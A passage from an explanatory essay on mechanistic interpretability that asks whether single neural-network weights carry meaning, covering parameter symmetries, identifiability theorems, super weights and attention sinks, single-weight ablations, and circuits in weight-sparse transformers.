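Someone who defends the connection account can accept all of this and answer that the word "neuron" was too narrow. Looking up the row for "IN" is equivalent to having an input unit for every token, switching on the one for "IN" and multiplying by its weights, so each entry in the row connects that unit to a coordinate of the stream. A bias connects a unit that always equals 1, which in Tracr's networks is an actual dimension of the stream. A gain connects a coordinate to its own rescaled version, and a query weight connects a coordinate of the stream to a coordinate of the query. The weight of 2 in the example also has a constant influence on the neuron's sum, because it always adds 2 when a goes from 0 to 1, whatever b is, and only the response of the rest of the network varies.

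This reply is correct. Almost every parameter multiplies one number to help compute another, and the connection account describes that step exactly. Under the tests for representation, the account gives a parameter a causal role but no content, because "multiply by 0.04" can't be right or wrong about the world.

A stronger version of the account makes up for this by adding the condition that a parameter can be understood only once the activations at both of its ends are. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares parameters to a computer program's instructions and activations to its variables. The instruction y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. If researchers could divide a network's activations into features that each make sense on their own, each parameter would connect two of them, and researchers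 could read the parameters one at a time. The curve detectors come close to meeting this condition, but unit 4e:55 does not meet it.

This reasoning could be circular, since Olah adds that x and y get their meaning from what the program does with them. One way to avoid this is to start from the tokens, whose identity is known. Elhage and colleagues did this for transformers with attention but no MLP, by multiplying the matrices together until both ends of every connection were tokens. The simplest of these connections goes directly from the embedding to the unembedding and helps record facts such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". They compare understanding a one-layer model in this form to understanding a giant linear regression, with the same usual drawbacks. For example, a connection may be zero only because another head already does the same job.

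Each connection that becomes readable this way combines many parameters. In the small transformer, the direct connection from "IN" to "E" is a sum of 256 products, each of one embedding entry and one unembedding entry. This connection has a definite strength and a clear meaning at both ends, and it combines 512 parameters. Each of the 256 embedding entries for "IN" also helps set the direct connection from "IN" to each of the other 4,095 tokens.

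## Different numbers, same behaviour

In the house-price spreadsheet that listed floor area twice, coefficients of 200 and 0 gave the same predictions as coefficients of 100 and 1,076. Neural networks with different parameters can also behave identically. A symmetry is a change to a network's parameters that leaves its output the same for every possible input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also discusses looser kinds, such as changes that preserve only the average error on some body of data. The strict kind matters most here because the old and new parameters behave the same on any text.

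### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons. One has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the other has an incoming weight of 5 and an outgoing weight of −1. If the neurons swap places and keep their weights, the output stays the same, because the next step only adds up their contributions. For an input of 1, the output is 6 − 5 = 1 in either order. If only the incoming weights were swapped, the output would be 15 − 2 = 13.

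The MLP in Turner, Wu and Batson's small transformer has 1,024 neurons, which can be arranged in 1,024! equivalent orders, a number with 2,640 digits. Swapping neurons 203 and 5 would move a value of 0.04 from entry (17, 203) of the first matrix to entry (17, 5). The value would not change, so reordering makes only its position arbitrary.

Rescaling can also change a parameter's value without changing the network's behaviour. For an input of 4, a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 computes 8 and sends on 24. With weights of 20 and 0.3, it computes 80 and still sends on 24. For an input of −4, both versions send on 0. The scaling factor can be any positive number, as long as it multiplies all the neuron's incoming weights and its bias, and divides all its outgoing weights. It can't be negative, because ReLU would then let through what it used to block. Rescaling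 could therefore turn the 0.04 into 4 or 0.0004, but not −0.04.

Other nonlinear functions allow other changes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. It doesn't allow rescaling, but a tanh neuron behaves the same if all its incoming and outgoing weights change sign. Many recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals and only one of them goes through a nonlinear function. Li and Shen (2026) point out in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that the weights that produce the other signal can be multiplied by any positive or negative factor, provided the next matrix undoes the change.

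### Changing coordinates inside an attention head

In a head with one dimension, only the product of the query and key weights affected the score. With more dimensions, the coordinates can also be mixed without changing the score. For example, a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 2) have a dot product of 3 + 4 = 7. Adding the first query number to the second gives (1, 3), and subtracting the second key number from the first gives (1, 2). The dot product is still 1 + 6 = 7. This works for every query (a, b) and key (c, d), because a(c − d) + (a + b)d = ac + bd. To build the change into the weights, a programmer would add the first column of the query matrix to its second, and subtract the second column of the key matrix from its first. A weight of zero in the second column of the query matrix would probably become nonzero.

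In general, any invertible matrix M can multiply the query matrix if the transpose of its inverse multiplies the key matrix:

(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The value and output matrices can change in the same way, since (W_V M)(M⁻¹ W_O) = W_V W_O for any invertible matrix M. In the small transformer, M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and each head allows two such matrices, one for queries and keys and one for values and outputs. The four heads can also be arranged in any of 24 orders without changing the model's behaviour.

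The way a model encodes position can remove much of this freedom. Many current models use rotary encoding, which rotates each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Suppose two tokens are far enough apart that their rotations differ by a quarter turn. The query (1, 2) becomes (2, −1), and its dot product with the key (3, 2) is 4. The altered query (1, 3) becomes (3, −1), and its dot product with the altered key (1, 2) is 1, so the alteration now changes the result. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, with rotary encoding, each pair of coordinates can only rotate and stretch as a unit. In a head with 64 dimensions, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. The freedom in values and outputs is unaffected. The small transformer also keeps its full freedom in queries and keys, because it adds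 its sines and cosines before attention begins.

### Changing coordinates in the residual stream

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions, a token's vector was (3, 1), and a neuron applied weights of 2 and 5 to it. The neuron's weighted sum would be 6 + 5 = 11. If we replaced the second coordinate with the sum of both, the vector would become (3, 4). Changing the neuron's first weight from 2 to −3 and leaving the second at 5 would then give the same sum, −9 + 20 = 11.

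Changing the stream's coordinates requires matching changes to everything that writes to the stream or reads from it. In the small transformer, a programmer could take any invertible 256 × 256 matrix A, multiply the embedding and every other matrix that writes to the stream by A, and put A⁻¹ in front of every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding. The table of position numbers would also need multiplying by A, or the network would add old coordinates to new ones. Since that table is not a parameter, this is strictly a symmetry of the parameters and the table together.

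Normalization restricts the choice of A. RMS normalization, a common alternative to layer normalization, divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have an average square of 5. In the new coordinates they are (3, 4) and (1, 4), with average squares of 12.5 and 8.5, so the network would divide them by different amounts, and no fixed weight could correct for that. Changing to the sum and difference of the coordinates works, because it gives (4, 2) and (4, −2), which both have an average square of 10. Li and Shen describe the general rule, which allows one rotation or reflection, shared by all layers, and one overall scale. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, about half as many as A.

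Layer normalization also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Li and Shen remove that direction from everything the layers write to the stream, which makes the model equivalent to one with RMS normalization.

The last symmetry comes from the softmax. Adding the same 256 numbers to every column of the unembedding matrix shifts all the logits for a token by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a model without rotary encoding, a bias on the keys also has no effect on the output, because it adds the same amount to the score of every token a head can attend to.

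These freedoms add up to 99,584 adjustable numbers in the small transformer, about 3.5 per cent of its parameters: 1,024 from rescaling neurons, 32,768 from the heads, 65,536 from the stream and 256 from the logits. In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) counted over 1.1 million redundant dimensions from attention alone in a transformer with 110 million parameters, or about 1 per cent. So symmetries account for only a small part of the ways a model's parameters can vary. But they affect every matrix, and with a suitable choice of coordinates, almost any single entry can take any value without changing the model's behaviour.

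### What follows for meaning

A single parameter value cannot carry meaning by itself, because a change of coordinates can alter it without changing the model's behaviour. Such a change could turn the 0.04 in the first MLP matrix into −7 while the model still gave the same probabilities for every text. If the model was right about how often "E" follows "IN" before the change, it is still right afterwards, so nobody could work out what the model has right from that one value.

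The argument rules out a dictionary that gives the meaning of 0.04 by itself, but a weight could still help to represent something once the coordinates and the other weights are fixed. A longitude similarly depends on the choice of meridian. Paris is about 2.3 degrees east of Greenwich, but its longitude was zero on old French maps because they measured from Paris. A reader needs to know the meridian to use the number, but the number still describes where a place is.

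Someone could also deny that networks with the same outputs must represent the same things. Andy Clark, for example, looked for similarities between networks in how their activations group the inputs. But symmetries can change this grouping too, which is the subject of *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). Suppose two ReLU neurons respond to three inputs with (1, 3), (2, 3) and (1, 5). The first input is closer to the second than to the third. If the first neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights are divided by ten, the network's outputs stay the same, but the responses become (10, 3), (20, 3) and (10, 5), and the first input is now closer to the third. So distances between activations should be interpreted as cautiously as weights.

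A looser kind of agreement between models is better established. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, except in degenerate cases, the final-layer activations of two models with the same behaviour differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift. So if a linear formula can recover a property from one model's final layer, another linear formula can recover it from the other's.

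### Coordinates that the design or the training prefers

A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that something in the network's design or training singles out, so the argument so far, which assumes all coordinates are equally good, doesn't fully apply. Neurons have a privileged basis because of their nonlinear function. Suppose two neurons have the values 1 and −1 before ReLU, which turns them into (1, 0). If we first replace the values with their sum and difference, we get (0, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and converting back gives (1, −1). Mixing the neurons changes the result, so we can generally only reorder and stretch them without changing the network's behaviour.

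By design, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Yet Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that its individual coordinates behave differently from random directions in trained models. They ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributed the difference to Adam, the standard refinement of gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large that parameter's slopes have been. If two parameters have slopes of 4 and 1, plain gradient descent moves them in the ratio 4 to 1, while Adam's first step moves them by equal amounts. If the axes were rotated so that one pointed straight up the slope, Adam would instead step straight down it, so its path depends on the choice of axes.

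*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* compares training a network as usual with rotating its parameters, training it, and rotating them back. Plain gradient descent produces the same model either way, but Adam produces a different one.

Some of the favoured coordinates have a known function. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied coordinates of the last layer that take extreme values for most inputs. They found that these coordinates push the model towards predicting frequent words, an effect the model can block by putting opposing weight on the remaining coordinates. Stream coordinates are therefore not always meaningless in practice, and the unrotated coordinates of a trained model are worth examining. But a programmer could rotate the finished model so that the same signal was spread over every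 coordinate, and it would predict frequent words exactly as before, because the signal belongs to a direction in the stream that training happened to line up with an axis.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, also makes some equivalent solutions more likely than others. A neuron with weights of 2 and 3 has a penalty of 13, while the equivalent neuron with weights of 20 and 0.3 has a penalty of 400.09. The penalty is lowest, at 12, when both weights equal √6. After training with weight decay, the size of a neuron's weights is therefore less arbitrary than the symmetry suggests. But the penalty is the same for all rotated versions of the stream, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of squares.

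Researchers who ignore these choices can misjudge which parts of a model are important. If a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 become 20 and 0.3, the slope of the loss with respect to the query weight falls to a tenth and the slope for the key weight grows tenfold. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that such rescaling can change how attention heads rank by the size of their slopes, although the heads behave exactly as before. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore argue that the symmetries of attention also explain why sharpness, a measure of how fast the loss rises around a solution, predicts so little about transformers.

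### How much behaviour determines

Mathematicians have also asked the reverse question of whether two networks that behave identically must have parameters related by a known symmetry. For tanh networks the answer is mostly yes. As Zhao and colleagues recount, Sussmann proved in 1992 that two networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons compute the same function only if they differ by the order and signs of their neurons. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended this to any number of layers, under certain conditions.

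In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof. It extends the network's output to complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points. For a neuron in the first layer, the spacing of these points gives the size of its weight (doubling the weight halves the spacing), and their offset gives its bias. The points for neurons in each later layer crowd around those of the layer before, so the number of levels of crowding gives the number of layers. In principle, someone who knew a network's output for every input could recover all its weights.

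The theorem requires all weights and biases to be non-zero, the biases within a layer to differ in size, and certain ratios of weights not to be simple fractions. Numbers drawn at random almost always meet these conditions. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, object that practical networks often don't, because they may lack biases or some of the connections. They also show that the theorem has to exclude networks in which two neurons in a layer are clones, with the same incoming weights and bias. Only the sum of the clones' outgoing weights affects the next layer, as with the two columns for floor area.

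ReLU networks have extra symmetries. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives an example in which these two formulas agree for all x and y:

ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

Every incoming weight has changed sign, which rescaling can't do. The function stays the same because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and the three neurons' inputs add up to a constant. But according to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), a ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are all at least two units wide has some parameter settings for which the function determines the weights and biases, apart from the order and scaling of the neurons.

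*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) gave the corresponding theorem for attention. With rare exceptions, two attention layers that compute the same function differ only in the order of their heads and in the two matrices M per head. The exceptions include layers in which two heads share a query-key product. Tran and colleagues extended the theorem to rotary encoding. Wang and Wang found the same symmetry groups and tested them on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The permitted changes preserved the outputs to the limit of the computer's precision, while other changes caused large errors.

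The symmetries of a whole transformer are less settled than those of a single layer. Wang and Wang describe a model's symmetries as the combined symmetries of its separate layers. This leaves out the rotation of the residual stream that all layers share. Tran and colleagues know of no complete account that covers the layers of a deep model together.

These theorems weaken the case for calling weights arbitrary. In a tanh network that meets Fefferman's conditions, the network's behaviour determines the size of every weight. But a number can be fully determined without representing anything, like the middle digits of a phone bill's total.

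### Aligning separately trained networks

If two networks learn the same thing from different random starting weights, undoing the symmetries should bring their parameters closer together. Researchers usually test this by blending the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measuring the barrier, which is the highest loss of any blend minus the average loss of the two original networks. Early methods, such as Git Re-Basin, only reordered neurons. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Git Re-Basin with practical algorithms for merging independently trained models.

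Li and Shen tried a fuller set of symmetries on pairs of Pythia language models. The barriers, measured on Wikipedia text, were as follows.

| Method | 160 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Blending the raw weights | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Making the weights as similar as possible first | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Adjusting both models' coordinates to lower the blend's loss | 0.18 | 0.23 |

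A rise in loss of 6.28 reduces the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of more than 500, while a rise of 0.18 reduces it by about a sixth. The adjustments never change what either original model does, so most of the raw barrier must come from mismatched coordinates.

There are reasons to be cautious about the middle row, though. Making the weights look alike hardly helped, and finding coordinates that worked took a search that used text. A good blend is also weaker evidence than matching weights, because two different solutions can have a workable one between them. The method left a much higher barrier in OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Tran and colleagues, who matched weights without using text, found low barriers between fully retrained models on small datasets, but not on large ones such as WikiText-103. The different methods probably explain part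 of the disagreement with Li and Shen.

### What survives the symmetries

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the query-key and value-output products as the standard description of a head, because no choice of M affects them. But a change of coordinates in the residual stream alters both products. W_Q W_Kᵀ becomes A⁻¹ W_Q W_Kᵀ A⁻ᵀ, so a single entry is as arbitrary as a single weight. This arbitrariness goes away only when both ends of a connection are things that A can't mix.

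The wavelengths in O'Brien and Opie's colour networks met this condition. In a transformer, the tokens are fixed by the vocabulary, and the neurons are fixed apart from their order and scale. Multiplying the matrices between such fixed points makes A cancel. For the small transformer, this gives quantities such as these:

| Quantity | Parameters it combines | What the symmetries above can still change |
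|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of "IN" on the logit of "E", minus its effect on another token's logit | 768 | Nothing |
| Part of a head's score that comes from the embeddings of two given tokens | 33,280 | The head's number |
| Effect of a token's embedding, through a head's values and outputs, on the difference between two logits | 33,536 | The head's number |
| Direct effect of "IN" on one neuron's sum | 512 | The neuron's number, and a positive factor |

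In deeper models, the direct effect of one neuron on a later one (a virtual weight) also stays the same under these parameter changes, except that it depends on how the two neurons are scaled. A direction in the residual stream stays the same too, as long as its description is updated to match the coordinates.

These could each have a meaning, but some will not, for other reasons. For example, unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 is a ReLU neuron, so reordering and rescaling can't split it into parts, but it is still polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features.

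## What removing one parameter shows

No symmetry changes the direct effect of "IN" on the choice between "E" and another token, but that effect combines 768 parameters. The simplest way to study one parameter is to remove it. In a single-weight ablation, a researcher sets one weight to zero, leaves the others unchanged, and runs the model again on the same text. The rise in average loss measures how much the weight matters. To find where it matters, the researcher compares the predictions before and after, token by token, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same.

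Ablation directly tests a parameter's causal role, but the result depends on the rest of the network. In the spreadsheet that listed floor area twice, with coefficients of 100 and 1,076, deleting either one halves the part of each price that comes from floor area. With coefficients of 200 and 0, deleting the 200 removes that whole part and deleting the 0 changes nothing, although the two spreadsheets make the same predictions. Rotating the residual stream, which is a symmetry of the network, also changes the result, because entry (17, 203) then holds a different mixture of the old weights. Rescaling a neuron is a symmetry too, but it doesn't affect the test because zero times any factor is still zero.

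A large effect also doesn't show that a weight carries information about the text, because deleting a weight that only acts as a bias can disrupt every prediction.

### The super weight

Llama-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about 7 billion parameters. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that deleting just one of them leaves the model unable to produce meaningful text. Such a deletion can multiply a model's perplexity by about a thousand and reduce its accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the small transformer's loss of 3.33 corresponds to a perplexity of about 28.) Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, did little harm.

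The super weight is in the third layer's MLP, where it multiplies the output of neuron 7003 and the result is added to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. Finding it takes one run of the model. According to Apple's summary of its research, a super weight produces an extremely large activation. A spike in the inputs to the MLP's last matrix identifies the neuron, and a spike in the outputs identifies the coordinate.

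Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in five models for which coordinates were already known:

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | too large to compute |
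| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | too large to compute |

In five other models, they deleted the two largest weights they could find in the same kind of matrix, with no measurable effect. They correctly conclude that size alone doesn't identify a super weight, but those five models may still have super weights elsewhere. One of them, Llama-3.2-1B, produces the extreme activations that super weights cause in other models.

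### How one weight can affect every prediction

The mechanism is clearest in Llama-2-7B, because two groups arrived at the same weight from different directions. Apple's list gives its super weight as the one from neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533 in the second layer. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, were trying to explain why attention heads give so much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. They traced the cause to neuron 7890 and found that it writes a huge value into coordinate 2533. Together with Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, they give roughly this account:

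1. The first token can attend only to itself. Later tokens receive averages over several tokens, so the first token's vector looks different from theirs.
2. Neuron 7890 has exceptionally large incoming weights. It responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others.
3. Most of the neuron's outgoing weights are close to zero, but a few are large. The super weight is one of these, and it puts an enormous number into coordinate 2533.
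4. The number stays in the residual stream until layers near the end of the network cancel it.
5. In the layers between, normalization divides the first token's vector by its overall size. The spike accounts for nearly all of that size, so the other coordinates shrink to almost nothing, and the vector comes out nearly the same for every text.

Attention heads can use this constant vector as a place to put attention they don't need elsewhere. A head's shares of attention must add up to 1, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still attend to something. This is usually a token with little content, called an attention sink.

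The spike is so large because each neuron in the gated MLP multiplies two signals. Suppose a neuron takes its input from one coordinate, with a weight of 2 for the gate signal and 3 for the other. The gate signal goes through SiLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. An input of 0.8 produces about 1.33 × 2.4 = 3.2, while an input of 8.8 produces 17.6 × 26.4, or about 465. Making the input 11 times as large therefore makes the output about 145 times as large.

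Something similar happens in Llama-3.2-1B. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that coordinate 894 of the input to one early MLP was 8.8 for the first token of a random text and at most about 1 for the other four tokens. When they fed the MLP random numbers, its output spiked if they put the largest number in coordinate 894, but not if they put it in coordinate 0 or 1742. Their analysis shows that for a large enough input, the output grows with the square of coordinate 894, and nearly all of it comes through a single neuron. Sun and colleagues had also derived a squared response, but they assumed that SiLU passes the gate signal almost unchanged for these tokens. Mao and colleagues found that this was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined.

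### Importance without a subject

Hardly any parameter could have a stronger causal role than a super weight, but the evidence that it stores information is much weaker. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues probed, at least 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first in the text, so the spike depends on a token's position and hardly at all on which word it is. The spike's size also varied with the training recipe. In two 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in weight decay, the largest activation was 3,818 with weight decay and 12,275 without it, although the models' perplexities were 10.1 and 10.4. A super weight's value may therefore reflect how the model was trained more than the text it was trained on.

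A super weight might represent the start of the text. When Li and colleagues stopped the eleventh token from attending to earlier ones, it became an attention sink too. If the spike means "this is the first token", the model misrepresented the eleventh token as the first. But full stops and line breaks can also produce spikes, apparently because some heads make them attend mostly to themselves. Even if the spike has a meaning, the super weight only helps set its size.

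The super weight might also represent something about common words. Apple reports that the spike makes words such as "the" less likely, and that their probability rises sharply once the super weight is removed. The rise could be a symptom of more general damage, since a model that can no longer use its context properly might fall back on words that are common everywhere. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a different failure after a related ablation. When researchers deleted the weights leading into the neurons that spike at the start of a text, one model merely repeated the user's prompt.

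Sun and colleagues also showed that a model doesn't need the spikes if it learns without them. They trained versions with different normalization, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to between 92 and 520. Perplexity was 9.8 to 10.0, slightly better than the original 10.1, and heads still used attention sinks. So the spike is one way of doing a job that other designs do differently. A model that has come to rely on the spike fails without it, but that failure doesn't show that the spike carries information about the text.

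Subramanian and colleagues tested whether adjusting super weights is an efficient way to teach a model, as it might be if those weights held knowledge. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 60.7 per cent to about 25 per cent, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy to 64.2 per cent, although they ran that comparison only once. They describe super weights as fixed amplifiers whose inputs further training can adjust. The experiment is weaker evidence about super weights than it looks, because OLMo-1B has only two published super weights, so nearly all the weights in the "largest" sets must have been other weights.

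### Training a model to use few weights

Super weights are rare, and removing a typical weight changes so little that the effect is hard to describe. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights from Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters, they found none whose removal changed the loss by as much as 0.0001. To find single weights with larger and more specific effects, they turned to models in which training had left few weights to carry out the computation.

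Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained weight-sparse models on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. All the weights can be nonzero at the start, but the share allowed to be nonzero falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again because the program keeps computing its gradient.

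Sparsity also removes much of the freedom to rotate the residual stream, because a rotation would generally fill in the zeros. It therefore makes sense to look for meaning in the coordinates in which the matrices are sparse.

One of the models has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues found that it does so with two neurons and one attention head:

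- One neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark. The head uses it as a key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
- The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The head uses it as a value, which tells the last token which mark to predict.

This task uses nine of the 41 connections between these parts and the rest of the network. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for their explanation than a tidy diagram, because they predicted the mistake before anyone had seen it.

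The models also include one dense matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens. Each model adds the row for the latest token directly to the logits, so the sparse weights don't need to store which token tends to follow which. Each parameter in this matrix is easy to read because it is the amount that one token adds to the logit of another.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, sparser weights make the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

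### A rule for when a weight matters

Of the four models whose MLP weights Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, one was a sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues. Two were small models of simple stories, one sparse and one dense, from Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The fourth was Pythia-70m. For each weight, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model with and without the weight, and compute the KL divergence at every token.
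2. Rank the tokens by KL divergence, and keep the top ones that together account for 90 per cent of the total, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Show these to a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, and have it write 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a short piece of Python that answers yes or no for any token in a text.
4. Score every rule by restoring the weight at some tokens and not others, and keep the best.

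The scoring uses four losses. L₀ is the loss of the intact model and L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_yes is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule says yes, and L_no the loss with it restored only where the rule says no. The two scores are:

recovery = 1 − (L_yes − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_no − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. To pass, it needs a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. For example, removing one weight from the Python model raises the loss by 0.00042. The best rule for that weight picks out the tokens "import" and "from". Restoring the weight only at those tokens undoes the whole rise, and restoring it only at the other tokens undoes none of it.

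Limiting a rule to at most half the tokens excludes rules that select every token and makes it hard for a rule to pass by luck. A rule that selects a random 40 per cent of tokens should recover about 40 per cent of the damage, and the opposite rule, which selects the remaining tokens, should recover the other 60 per cent.

A rule can still fit chance features of the text it came from, so the pass rates fall when the rules are tested on one new text, and fall again when the average over ten more texts must be reliably high. The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled.

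| Model | Same text | One new text | Robust over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The study's abstract gives a different figure for sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent, which the body of the study never derives. This range lies between the sparse models' rates on one new text and their robust rates, and is near the 20 to 30 per cent reported for weights with large effects. The robust rates are safer to quote, and they also show the widest gap between sparse and dense models. In the sparse models, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores between weights persisted from text to text, compared with 47 per cent in Pythia-70m.

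The absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the rules and what the rules may contain. Switching to another language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. One weight in the Python model helps avoid closing a string too early. The best rule for it scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token and 0.83 when they could refer back eight tokens; a pass is 0.75. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that a short Python rule can't express.

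Some of the rules give more detail than a neuron's label does. In the sparse story model, one neuron responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Of its 20 most influential incoming weights, six matter around verbs of speech and increase the neuron's activation. Three matter around verbs such as "thought" and "believed" and decrease it, and seven matter mainly around commas and full stops. Not all of these rules passed the test, but they suggest that weights into the same neuron can have different effects.

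The phrase "what the weight is used for" appears in the study's abstract, but the "import" rule doesn't establish that much. The rule gives the weight a specific causal role and suggests that the training data contained import statements. It doesn't specify whether the weight makes module names more likely or something else less likely, so we can't use it to work out what would count as an error in what the weight does.

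### Small circuits that mislead

Much of the case for sparse models rests on circuits, which Drori argues can be readable and still wrong. Gao and colleagues extract a circuit by pruning, searching for the smallest set of neurons and channels that can do a task when everything else is frozen at its average value. Circuits found this way are about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with the same loss.

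Removing many parts at once can create abilities that the intact model lacks. Suppose four parts add 3, −3, 1 and −1 to a word's score. The intact model gives the word a score of 0, but deleting only the −3 raises it to 3. A search over which parts to delete can find such combinations.

Drori tested for this with sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he", in which the model has to choose a pronoun that matches the name. Pruning found a circuit of about 10 parts. Drori then changed the correct answers to nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, and pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but there was no reason for the intact model to contain a circuit for that task.

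Other circuits did a real task in the wrong way. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Because the examples used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one, choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name worked just as well. Pruning often produced a circuit that followed only this rule and failed when both names had the same gender, where the intact model was right 81 per cent of the time. Drori also found parts that tracked the gender of a name in the pruned circuit but not in the intact model.

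Drori set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the pronoun task would then have had about 100 parts. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse check, deleting only the circuit from an otherwise intact model, and performance fell sharply. This shows that the parts matter to the intact model, but they could still play a different role there than in the isolated circuit. Drori criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

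This problem applies less to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who remove one weight at a time from an otherwise complete model and so can't create a new ability by combining many deletions. Their method can instead miss weights that matter. If two weights do the same job and either is enough, removing either one alone has no effect, so both look useless. A reply to Drori's post suggests a stricter test for circuits, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which supposedly irrelevant parts to delete.

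## Features that share dimensions, and the weights between them

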